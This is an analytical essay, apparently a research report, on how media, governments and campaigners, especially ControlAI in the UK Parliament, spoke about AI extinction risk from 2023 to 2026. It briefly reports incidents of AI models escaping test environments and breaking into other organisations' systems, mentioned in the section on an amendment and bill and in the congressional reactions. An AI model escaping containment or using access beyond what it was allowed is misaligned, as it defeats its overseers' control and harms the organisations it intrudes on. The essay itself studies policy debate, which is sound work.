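*How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) gives the best count of press coverage, based on 5,846 articles mentioning AI from 18 popular English-language news sites. The average rose from 132 articles a month in the six months before ChatGPT's release to 842 a month in the six months after. Warning language became about three times as common in sentences about AI. Two people separately classified a sample of 400 sentences about danger and found that the share presenting AI as the source of the danger had risen from about a third to about two thirds.

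This supports the rival explanation. The data end on 31 May 2023, one day after the statement, so nearly all of the increase came before it, and the surge in articles began when ChatGPT appeared. Much of the new worry also concerned fraud and other misuse rather than extinction. However, mentions of vague threats from AI became about twice as common in the sample, and reporters relied more on experts and leaders than before. Ryazanov and colleagues didn't try to separate the effect of ChatGPT from that of the people warning about it, and the pause letter and Hinton's resignation both fell within the second period.

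Grace had predicted that later speakers would have more to lose than earlier ones, and some did. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter, six of them anonymously, asking for the right to warn the public about risks from AI, including extinction. Unlike Hinton, who could retire, current employees could lose their jobs or shares. The anonymous signatures suggest that some employees were still afraid to speak after the 2023 statement, even at companies whose leaders had signed it.

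### Bletchley Park

The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had responded to the statement by saying his government was looking at it very carefully. In October he quoted the statement in a speech, adding that people shouldn't lose sleep over the risk. A week later he hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute.

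Each government could now see that the others would sign a statement containing the word "catastrophic", but it learned less about how worried the others were. The declaration didn't mention extinction, covered deliberate misuse as well as accidents, and committed nobody to a particular law. As with the open letter of 2015, agreement was broad partly because signing committed the signatories to so little.

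### Sacramento, Paris and two new names

The first major test of what people would accept to reduce the risk came in California. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, would have required any developer that spent more than $100 million training an AI model to write and follow a plan to prevent disasters, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Hinton and Bengio supported it. OpenAI, Meta and DeepMind's parent company, Google, opposed it, as did some prominent researchers and members of Congress. Anthropic criticised an early version and later said the benefits of an amended one probably outweighed its costs. The bill's backers disagreed about how bluntly to talk about extinction. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

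In his veto message, Newsom wrote that California couldn't wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill applied only to the largest and most expensive models, when smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it didn't account for how people would use them. He also wanted rules based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading. The message doesn't show whether his objections were sincere or a respectable way to please an important industry.

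The change of tone was more obvious at the Paris summit in February 2025, whose organisers called it the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance said he hadn't come to talk about AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" wouldn't win the AI future. The United States and Britain both declined to sign the final declaration, but for different reasons. The British government complained that the text didn't deal adequately with national security, which is closer to asking for more attention to serious dangers than less.

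Within days of the summit, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes' work on catastrophic risks changed less than the new names suggest, and officials in both countries could still raise those risks if they described them as security concerns. The British institute kept working on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, though the government said the institute would no longer deal with bias or freedom of speech. The American one kept a remit to study dangers such as biological and chemical weapons.

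### Changed minds or a higher price for speaking

No survey tracked the same experts from Bletchley to Paris, so there is no direct evidence of whether they privately became less worried. Field's survey of AI experts came out in the same month as the Paris summit, but it measured their views only once.

The best-known experts showed no sign of having changed their minds. In December 2024 Hinton put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within 30 years at 10% to 20%. Bengio led an international scientific report on AI's dangers, published two weeks before the Paris summit. Amodei called that summit a missed opportunity. More than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter supporting SB 1047, although several of those companies opposed it. All these people were still stating their views publicly, but governments had become less interested in hearing them.

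Altman's case is different. In May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that things could go "quite wrong" and, as Roose reports, supported requiring government licences for developers of the most powerful models. Two years later he told senators that it would be disastrous to make companies get government approval before releasing such models. He may have come to think that licences were a bad idea, or that the danger was smaller. He may also have been adapting to an administration that disliked regulation. Since a call for rules made a technology executive look responsible in 2023, Kuran's idea of preference falsification could apply to his statements in 2023, in 2025 or in both years.

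There is even less evidence about politicians. Vance had never campaigned about extinction risk, so his speech doesn't look like an attempt to hide private worry. When voters replace one set of officials with another, public statements can change completely without anyone changing their mind or concealing anything. Worried officials who stayed on under the new administration did face a greater risk if they said so, and probably knew it. That would be an accurate second-order belief, and telling these officials how many colleagues agreed with them wouldn't have removed the risk from their superiors.

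### Boredom

The political scientist Anthony Downs described in 1972 how public interest in a problem tends to rise and fall while the problem stays much the same. Experts know about it first. Then some event alarms the public, which is confident at first that somebody can fix it. People gradually realise how much a solution would cost and who would have to pay. Some become discouraged and others bored, and interest moves to something newer. Downs called this the issue-attention cycle, and thought it most likely when a problem doesn't hurt most people day to day, when the arrangements that cause it benefit many people or a powerful few, and when the problem stops being exciting.

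AI risk meets the first two conditions, and SB 1047 looks very much like the point at which people realized how much addressing the risk would cost. Downs also expected the institutions founded in the enthusiastic phase to outlast it, as the two renamed institutes did. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* suggests reasons that the public might lose interest in extinction particularly quickly. People avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and see no connection between the story and their own lives.

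AI itself never became boring, however. New models kept it in the news, and Pew Research Center surveys found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in 2023, and 50% in 2025. Those figures measure concern about AI in general, which could stay high while people thought less often about extinction. The timing is a bigger problem for Downs's account, because public interest would fade gradually, but the sharpest changes came with a governor's signature and a new administration. Interest in AI can also recover. Ryazanov and colleagues cite earlier researchers who found that press coverage declined after 2018 and took this to be the end of the hype.

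### Lobbying and elections

The change of government explains the American part of the retreat better than boredom does. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office, three weeks before Vance spoke in Paris. But the change of government can't explain the veto in California, where a Democrat made the decision more than a month before the election. It also doesn't directly explain Britain's behaviour. The Labour government that took office in July 2024 had promised binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, but had not introduced them when it renamed the institute.

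Lobbying fits the Californian case well. Companies said the bill would slow innovation and drive developers away, and some opponents added that it would help China. A governor can act on such arguments without misjudging anyone's opinion. But lobbying can also change what politicians think other people believe. Newsom's staff may have mistaken companies' messages for public opinion, as congressional staffers tended to do in Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues' experiment, but nobody has shown that they did.

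Britain's decisions may also have depended on what its ministers expected the United States to do. A medium-sized country gains little from strict rules if the United States rejects them, and may lose investment. Once British ministers expected Washington to lose interest in safety, they had reason to talk about security and growth, whatever they thought of the danger. This is the logic of the hearing model, applied to governments instead of legislators. But this explanation of their motives is a guess, and ministers also had a struggling economy to think about.

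Lobbying and the change of government together explain more of the retreat than hidden beliefs do. But expectations still matter, because an industry can more easily defeat a bill when politicians think few of their colleagues would defend it.

### Doubts about the evidence

Some people opposed action on extinction because they thought the case for it was weak. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay published while California was debating SB 1047, considers three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past events, as insurers do to estimate the chance of a car accident, but no past event resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The second is to use a physical theory, as astronomers do to calculate the risk from asteroids, but nobody has such a theory for AI. The third is personal judgement, and experts' judgements vary enormously. In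 a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median for people with excellent records on other forecasts was 0.38%. Participants had months to persuade one another, but few changed their minds.

Track records don't help much either. The essay describes a hypothetical forecaster who is perfect except that they never give any event less than a 1% chance. It would take around a hundred million forecasts for a common scoring method to expose this habit reliably, so someone who greatly exaggerates the chance of rare disasters can have an excellent record.

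The essay also argues that there is social pressure towards alarm in the AI safety community, where a high estimate of the chance of doom has become a way to show commitment. If so, some people may be exaggerating their fear in public, which would be preference falsification in the opposite direction from the one Hendrycks described. Like Keynes's newspaper competition, the tournament also rewarded people for predicting one another's choices, so its published results could become an anchor for future forecasters.

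A 2023 *Nature* editorial dismissed talk of extinction as fearmongering. In *Big bang, low bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2024) replies that a danger that could kill everyone must be extremely unlikely before it is safe to ignore, and he thinks the editors couldn't have had the expertise to be so sure. As a crude comparison, he notes that commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers aimed for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000, while its engineers thought the true figure was closer to 1 in 100. There were no large statistical trials then either, but the managers still had to decide whether to launch.

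The disagreement is mostly about who has to prove their case. Price puts the burden of proof on those who would set the danger aside. The essay puts it on a government that wants to restrict what people do, because the government must be able to justify its reasons to those the restrictions disadvantage. Newsom's demand for empirical analysis put it on the bill's supporters. One can accept Price's argument for studying the danger closely and still doubt that a guess of 3% justifies a particular law.

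Critics published most of the main objections within weeks of the extinction statement, months before Bletchley, and AI became more capable between then and Paris. Doubts about the evidence can explain why many people never supported action on AI risk, but not why governments listened to one side in 2023 and the other in 2025.

### The charge of distraction

Many critics also objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI is already causing, such as discrimination, fraud and surveillance. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reports that the AI researcher Timnit Gebru called such talk a diversion tactic by people who had invested heavily in AI companies. The full version of Bristow and colleagues' paper, *Views on AI aren't binary -- they're plural* (2023), lists ways the companies could benefit from it. Talk of extinction could make their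 products sound powerful, which attracts investors, and make their executives seem indispensable to regulators. It could also let the companies ask for rules about future systems while avoiding questions about copyright today. Even Guterres, who took the scientists' warning seriously, said that it must not distract from the damage digital technology was already doing.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested part of this charge through three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's dangers.

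The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings for immediate harms also rose slightly, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, although the second increase could have been chance. They should have fallen if the charge were right. In every group in the third experiment, participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

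One result did suggest a distraction effect. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third experiment, which was larger, the difference was 0.11 points in the other direction and probably due to chance. The experiments therefore give little reason to think that reading about extinction makes people care less about present harms.

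But Hoes and Gilardi measured concern immediately after people had read a few headlines, and the critics were mainly worried about attention. A person can worry about two things at once, but a committee that devotes its only hearing to extinction has no time left for discrimination. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the research, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but leave open its effects on funding, expertise and what regulators work on. The British institute illustrates what such competition might look like, since ministers kept its work on catastrophic dangers but removed bias from its remit. They were retreating from the language of safety at the time, though, so the extinction statement is very unlikely to have swayed them.

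The charge also gave people a new reason to keep quiet. A researcher who mentioned extinction risked looking like a crank in 2015 and like a spokesman for OpenAI in 2024. Critics of the companies may also have avoided admitting to their allies that they found some of the warnings plausible. Bristow and colleagues recommend that people in each camp say openly when they agree with the other camp, so that colleagues who privately share that view don't each assume they are alone.

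## Asking lawmakers to speak openly about extinction, 2024 to 2026

In late 2024, as governments were losing interest in AI safety, the campaign group ControlAI began asking British legislators, one at a time, to sign a statement that mentioned extinction. It wanted to make concern about AI risk common knowledge in Parliament, on the theory that each public supporter would make the next one easier to recruit. The campaign is the closest any has come to testing that theory on politicians, but it had no comparison group, and most of the figures come from ControlAI or its allies.

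### From a cold email to a signature

ControlAI had about three people working on the UK Parliament, and they started with no contacts there. García Martínez describes their method in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI. That was slow, so she also wrote to others without an introduction, and kept writing until they answered. More of them than she expected agreed to a 45-minute briefing.

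About 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI, mostly from using ChatGPT for simple tasks such as help with a speech, so most of them were probably not hiding a fear of extinction. Legislators who have never heard the argument that AI could cause extinction must first find it convincing before their colleagues' opinions can make them more willing to repeat it.

García Martínez advises against opening with the bare claim that AI could cause extinction, because the listener will ask how, and a campaigner has little authority to answer. Instead she shows parliamentarians the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement and watches them read the list of signatories. Some remark that even Bill Gates signed it. She also brings newspaper articles, which they often ask to keep, and a YouGov poll in which 87% of people wanted developers to prove that AI systems were safe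 before releasing them. Much of the briefing is therefore about what other people think. But the experts' signatures are also evidence about AI, so a legislator who signs afterwards could be responding to that evidence or to other people's views.

At the end, García Martínez asks the parliamentarian to publicly support ControlAI's own statement and to suggest a colleague who might be interested. ControlAI hopes supporters will then speak publicly about the subject and use their powers in Parliament, for example by leading a debate or proposing an amendment.

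The three-paragraph statement first says that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then contrasts specialised AI, which helps science and medicine, with superintelligent AI, which "would compromise national and global security". Finally, it says that the UK can get the benefits and limit the risks by keeping its promise to introduce binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

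By mid-May 2025, about six months into the campaign, a third of the parliamentarians who had met García Martínez had signed, despite the early prediction that nobody would sign anything mentioning extinction. AI probably hadn't changed many minds in so short a time, so the people who made the prediction seem to have misjudged their colleagues. But they may have been thinking of colleagues who hadn't been briefed, and they could have been right about those.

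The wording also makes signing easier than the prediction assumed. The word "extinction" appears only in a report of what other people have said, and that report is true whether or not the signatory agrees with them. Signatories themselves assert a danger to security and demand something Labour had already promised in its manifesto.

### Whether sign-ups accelerated

By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, according to an evaluation that lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. According to the same evaluation, about 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting.

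If each signature makes signing less risky for the next person, sign-ups should speed up. The published totals allow a rough check. A third of the first 70 or so parliamentarians is about 24. Booth (2025) reported in the *Guardian* that the total had passed 100 by 8 December 2025.

| Date | Total signatories | New signatories per month since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 0 | – |
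| Mid-May 2025 | about 24 | about 4 |
| 8 December 2025 | more than 100 | at least 11 |
| 5 May 2026 | 125 | fewer than 5 |

Sign-ups accelerated during 2025 and then slowed. In July 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel was still describing a coalition of "over 125". The threshold account predicts the acceleration. It can also explain the slowdown, if everyone with a low threshold had joined and the rest were waiting for a bigger crowd. Because it fits both patterns, neither is much evidence for it. The slowdown may instead have happened because ControlAI ran out of easy recruits, or because its staff were busy with debates and legislation.

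The share of meetings that produced a signature is more informative, because it doesn't depend on how many meetings the staff had time for. ControlAI had held more than 160 meetings by May 2026. If each was with one uncommitted politician, about 78 of them signed. About 24 of those signatures came from the first 70 meetings, which leaves 54 from the next 90, so the success rate rose from about a third to about 60%. By the same arithmetic, about 47 politicians signed without a meeting first, and emails from constituents account for only about five to ten signatures. A growing list of supporters could have both raised the success rate and led politicians to sign without a meeting.

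There are other explanations, though. García Martínez kept testing new arguments and examples, so her pitch probably improved. The introductions she asked for would have led her to sympathetic colleagues. Some politicians she met early may have signed months later, which would make the later meetings look more successful than they were. AI also kept advancing. ControlAI could have isolated the effect of the list by showing the names of existing supporters to a random half of the politicians it met and not mentioning them to the rest.

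No one seems to have asked parliamentarians, before and after the campaign, how many of their colleagues they thought were worried. The campaign aimed to change that belief, and the number of signatures doesn't show whether it did.

### Eight other campaigns

The evaluation compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it was among the fastest and most efficient. The evaluators declare a conflict of interest because they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that works with ControlAI and that some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and could comment on a draft. The evaluation recommends that people who fear extinction from AI give ControlAI more money.

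ControlAI recruited about 94 parliamentarians a year. Zero Hour, a small group campaigning for a climate and nature bill, recruited about 45 a year, although it started after Parliament had declared a climate emergency. Another climate group, the Conservative Environment Network, had 15 years to build a caucus that peaked at just over 130 MPs. ControlAI's subject was much newer to politicians than either group's. Some other comparisons are less useful, such as one with a Greenpeace campaign that mostly collected pledges from voters.

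ControlAI looks less exceptional if only MPs are counted. It had about 46 after 16 months, or 7% of the Commons. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 in about a year, though it had the advantage that 61% of the public already agreed with it. Separating MPs from peers matters because peers never face an election. Colleagues may tease a peer for talking about extinction, but no opponent can use the remark in a campaign against them.

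Signing a statement also takes little effort and doesn't commit a lawmaker to vote for anything, but such signatures can still precede a law. Friends of the Earth's campaign for a climate change act got 412 MPs, 64% of the total, to sign a parliamentary motion, which is one of the easiest ways for an MP to support a cause. The act passed in 2008. But that campaign had well over 100 staff and the support of a majority of MPs, and the government adopted its proposal.

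Most of ControlAI's supporters are backbenchers, who can make speeches but don't run departments. From late 2024 to the end of 2025, ministers disclosed at least 530 meetings with the AI industry and its supporters, and about one with ControlAI. The evaluators accept that the comparison is uneven, because ControlAI concentrated on backbenchers. Still, ministers could have remained unaware of the campaign, or unmoved by it, while support grew among backbenchers.

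### Two debates in one month

On 8 January 2026 the Conservative peer Lord Fairfax led a debate in the House of Lords on keeping advanced AI under control. According to Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that reproduces the official record, he called superintelligence an extinction threat and thanked ControlAI for helping with his speech. He had first raised the subject in the Lords in his twenties, so the campaign supported a view he already held and gave him an audience for it.

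Lord Goldsmith urged the government to join the parliamentarians who wanted a ban, "including many in this Room today". ControlAI's campaign had made it possible for him to use his colleagues' known opinions as an argument. Baroness Cass relied on experts instead, saying that if AI executives were worried, everyone should be. The Green peer Baroness Bennett doubted that current methods would produce human-level AI and spent most of her speech on power cuts and unreliable data.

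Some speakers still seemed to expect the warnings to be dismissed as Luddite. Baroness Browning said that it was not Luddite to raise such concerns, and Goldsmith said that nobody could dismiss the scientists behind the warnings as Luddites. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt opened a second debate, on an international moratorium, by stressing that he was not a Luddite.

Hunt also thanked ControlAI and told the House that momentum was building. Baroness Foster, in a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), said that two debates within a month showed how much concern was growing. She was inferring what her colleagues thought from what they did in public, as ControlAI hoped legislators would. But ControlAI had supported the lead speaker in both debates, so the debates were not independent signs of concern. Peers who didn't realise this could have overestimated how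 quickly worry was spreading without its help.

Speaking openly also brought out real disagreement. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium highly desirable but impossible in the short term, because President Trump's administration would obstruct it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Lord Tarassenko, who had talked to colleagues at the AI Security Institute, believed a moratorium would be unenforceable. He preferred a commission on the ethics of superintelligence and a consultation on regulating general AI. Lord Stevenson wanted the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence. None of these objections depends on a mistake about what other peers think, so more signatures wouldn't have answered them.

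### An amendment, a bill and a letter

On 18 March 2026 Sobel proposed amendment NC12 to a government cyber security bill. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. It would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one that threatened large-scale loss of life. It would also have required a report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* says the government later rejected the idea of a "kill switch".

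Sobel went further on 8 September, when he introduced a bill to ban the development and use of superintelligence in the UK. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI wrote this bill too. It would create criminal offences, restrict work that could lead to superintelligence, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban. Bills from individual members very rarely become law, and this one had no government support. Introducing it still let Sobel make the case in the Commons, where he said nobody knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control.

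Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back the bill. The group included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach.

That letter gathered signatures quickly, which is some evidence for ControlAI's theory. The group took 16 months to get 93 members at Westminster to sign a milder statement, but it gathered more than 70 signatures for an outright ban around the time the bill appeared. Supporters who already knew about one another may have found it easier to act together. Some had probably also signed the earlier statement, so ControlAI no longer had to persuade them.

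The evidence about AI had changed too. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had compromised three organisations. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, says another outside event, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic that September, did much to alert lawmakers.

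The bill defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously damage national security by getting round or neutralising human authorities. Neither this definition nor the one in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* mentions extinction, so even a group that prides itself on blunt speech used the language of security when drafting legislation. Some of its allies were blunter. In a commentary for the defence think tank RUSI, former defence secretary Des Browne argued for a ban and wrote that no state has an interest in a technology that "could extinguish humanity" (Browne, 2026).

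Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, announced that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would open a debate in the main chamber of the Commons on 19 November and call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

### What moved the prime minister

On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point, at which AI might improve itself without human direction. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he would respond by chairing a new cabinet committee on AI and using Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on keeping AI under human control, with openness about risks and independent checks on developers. The September letter had asked him to use the presidency to pursue a ban, but his plan did not include one.

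Burnham based his warning on a letter from the government's AI Security Institute. The institute believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI's abilities could grow faster than people's ability to control them, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The previous week, a cyberattack that may have involved AI had forced services at the Department for Work and Pensions offline. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes the writer Tom Ough, who thought Burnham had not cared much about the subject until the attack and the letter.

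On that account, the person with the most power responded to evidence and expert advice rather than to a coalition of backbenchers. But the attack can't be the whole explanation, because Davies had reported before it happened that Burnham considered Britain "uniquely positioned" to broker international cooperation on AI. Burnham had also noticed other people's attention as well as the danger, and told the committee it was "unbelievable" how fast the salience of AI had grown since he took office in July. He asked the institute to publish its letter, which gave him and everyone else in government an official document to cite, much like the alarms Grace described.

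ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May 2026, before Burnham took office. No public evidence shows whether that meeting, or the campaign as a whole, influenced his decision. The campaign could still have made it easier for him to announce a policy on losing control of AI, since a prime minister would rather not be the first person in Parliament to mention the subject.

### Soares's case for bluntness in Washington

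ControlAI also works in the United States. With the equivalent of little more than one full-time employee, it met 18 members of Congress and staff from over 90 offices in about nine months. Nate Soares's 2025 essay for MIRI also focuses largely on Washington. Soares thinks that people who worry about AI, especially those who work in policy, cause others to dismiss them. He says listeners are good at reading social cues, so they treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker treats it as an obvious and serious threat.

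Expecting ridicule can be self-fulfilling, even within a single conversation. An adviser who expects a senator to scoff mentions the risk of extinction from AI with an embarrassed laugh. The senator, who may have had no opinion, takes the laugh as a sign that serious people find the idea silly, and scoffs.

Soares uses "cowardice" to describe what people say rather than their tone. He mainly objects that they talk about smaller dangers than the ones that frighten them. Readers can accept his point about shame without sharing his certainty. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 5% can say so plainly, and would mislead people by sounding as sure as Soares.

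His dinner with an elected official illustrates the problem. The other guests dared to mention only Iran and nuclear material, and they clearly misjudged the official, who already feared extinction. But their cautious remark drew out the official's frank reply, so the story doesn't show that a blunt opening is necessary. The remark let the official decide how far to go, which is roughly how Grace thinks worry spreads.

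Soares's other main evidence is the reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Yudkowsky. Of the seven national security professionals they approached, five praised the book strongly, one gave a qualified endorsement and one didn't have time. People with a slight personal connection to them, such as the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, mostly responded well too.

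Most elected officials declined to comment, and private praise from members of Congress had not led to public endorsements. Recommending an alarming book is riskier for a sitting member than for a retired official, because the member may have to explain the recommendation to voters and party leaders.

### Replies to Soares

Soares acknowledges the objection that politicians tell people what they want to hear. This objection is stronger against the private praise, which commits nobody to anything. It is weaker against the dinner, because the official there went well beyond anything the guests had said, though he may have known who Soares was and guessed what would please him.

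His evidence is also selected, and he is fairly open about how. Few of the celebrities he emailed without an introduction replied, and most people who work in AI declined to comment. The evidence from national security figures is harder to dismiss because he reports the results for everyone he remembers approaching. But seven people is a tiny sample, and he presumably chose those he thought might be receptive. The book's supporters show only that bluntness can win people over. Finding out whether it wins over more people than caution does would require trying both approaches on similar audiences.

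The most substantial disagreement is about SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. Soares had advised its drafters to be much more explicit about extinction and to demand rules strong enough to prevent it. They didn't, and the legislature weakened the bill further before passing it. One of the drafters, a friend of his, concluded that the advice had been wrong, because the bill had been slightly too controversial and a milder version might have become law.

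Soares drew the opposite lesson. He pointed to Senator Ted Cruz, who said regulation would put the United States behind China, and to JD Vance, who said it would protect established companies from new competitors. Both treated AI as an ordinary industry. Soares thinks the bill encouraged this, because people who expected everyone to die would be unlikely to respond by asking companies for annual reports. In his view, the mismatch made the bill's supporters look as if they were hiding their true motives.

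The drafter has the better argument about that bill. A stronger bill would have given opponents more to attack, and it's hard to name anyone who would have switched from opposing it to supporting it. Newsom also knew that eminent scientists were warning of catastrophe, so he didn't veto the bill out of ignorance of their message. Soares is more convincing about the longer term. Legislators learn little about why anyone is worried from a bill that avoids its real subject, so such a bill does little to help the next one.

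Soares concedes that he and his friend each found support for what they already believed, so the bill's defeat can't settle their disagreement. The same thing happened when Vance was asked whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might not pause. Some of Soares's friends took this to mean that Vance was committed to a race, while Soares was encouraged that Vance was considering the real problem.

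A similar dispute arose among campaigners outside Washington. About ten civil society organisations, most of which had supported a call for international limits on AI, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation. It referred to unacceptable risks but didn't name any, because the drafters feared that an official who disagreed about one risk would ignore the whole submission. One organisation refused to sign and sent its own submission, which named the risks. The drafters' reason was sensible, and leaving the risks unnamed may have got the joint submission a better hearing. But officials could not have learned from it that the drafters feared a catastrophe, and might reasonably have concluded that even campaigners didn't take extinction seriously.

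The book's endorsements eventually impressed Soares's friend, who said they were slightly at odds with the friend's own picture of the Overton window. The friend added that frankness working in 2025 didn't mean it would have worked in 2023. AI had become far more capable by then, which could have made listeners more receptive to any version of the message. By mid-2026, about 40 sitting members of Congress had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or losing control of AI, up from a handful in early 2023. Much of that growth came during years when, by Soares's own account, most of the people briefing lawmakers were too timid.

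## The Anthropic resignation of September 2026

On the evening of 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years training AI models, first at OpenAI and then, for a few months, at Anthropic. In seven posts he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" by racing to build AI that improves itself. By the next day the announcement had more than 115 million views, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and members of Congress from both parties were discussing it.

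Coxon's news was about what the people who build AI believe, and how differently they talk in public and in private. He disclosed almost nothing new about AI itself. He leaked no document and described no hidden accident, and the technology journalist Taylor Lorenz, quoted by Fortune (2026), criticised him for offering no "actual proof and receipts". He told Axios he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he was worried about what it would do under pressure later.

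### The colleagues who agreed

Coxon wrote that people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that many executives choose sensible-sounding words for the press but express fear in private. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), replied the same evening. He agreed that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", put the chance above 10% within the next decade, and said Anthropic didn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also called the risk from present models low (Common Dreams, *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Citing Internal Fears That AI 'Could Kill Us All'*).

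Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote that the more senior an employee was, the more concerned they generally were. Speaking for himself, he said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, according to Fortune (2026). A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Five days after the resignation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

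The software blogger paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, thinks these replies explain why the post spread. It had 169 million views by 13 September. When earlier researchers resigned with similar warnings, their former colleagues mostly said nothing, but this time current employees agreed at once. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this a preference cascade, meaning that each person who admits a hidden opinion makes it safer for the next to do so, as in Kuran's account of revolutions.

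That is plausible, but the order of events only partly supports it. paddo counts a warning by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, among the replies. But Pachocki had called for "extreme caution" in a blog post two days before Coxon resigned, according to a Wall Street Journal story republished by To Vima, so he can't have been following Coxon's example. Hourly view counts from before and after Hubinger's reply would show how much the reply contributed, but nobody seems to have published them.

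### Four reactions in Congress

International Business Times' *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* reports comments from four members of Congress. Among them, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, said Americans overwhelmingly wanted to ban superintelligence. Ted Lieu, a House Democrat, called the post "exhibit number 739" for passing a bipartisan AI Kill Switch Bill. Lori Trahan, another House Democrat, said it was past time for Congress to do its job, and mentioned AI models breaking out of their labs and researchers resigning.

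Sanders and Lieu already wanted legislation. The week before, Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence, and Lieu's joke about the exhibit number implies that he thought the case was complete long ago. The post prompted them to speak, but that is poor evidence that anyone's expectations had changed.

Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had earlier argued that regulation would put the United States behind China. On 9 September he said on the daytime television show *The View* that AI posed a "catastrophic risk" and that he had read Coxon's whole thread. He then recalled asking Elon Musk, on Cruz's podcast the previous year, how likely AI was to destroy humanity. Musk had said 10–20%.

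Cruz had therefore known for about a year that a leading AI executive put the risk that high. By September, though, a television audience was already talking about the subject. The claim about AI risk predicts this, because a politician should become more willing to discuss a danger when other people become more interested in it, even if his own information is old. But Cruz also had some new information. AI agents had broken into other companies' systems that summer, and he said the thread itself was highly concerning.

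### Whether executives were hiding anything

Coxon's claim describes preference falsification only if executives were hiding their fear to avoid social penalties. Hubinger, Marks and Benton confirmed that people at Anthropic were afraid, but that doesn't quite confirm that anyone had hidden their fear.

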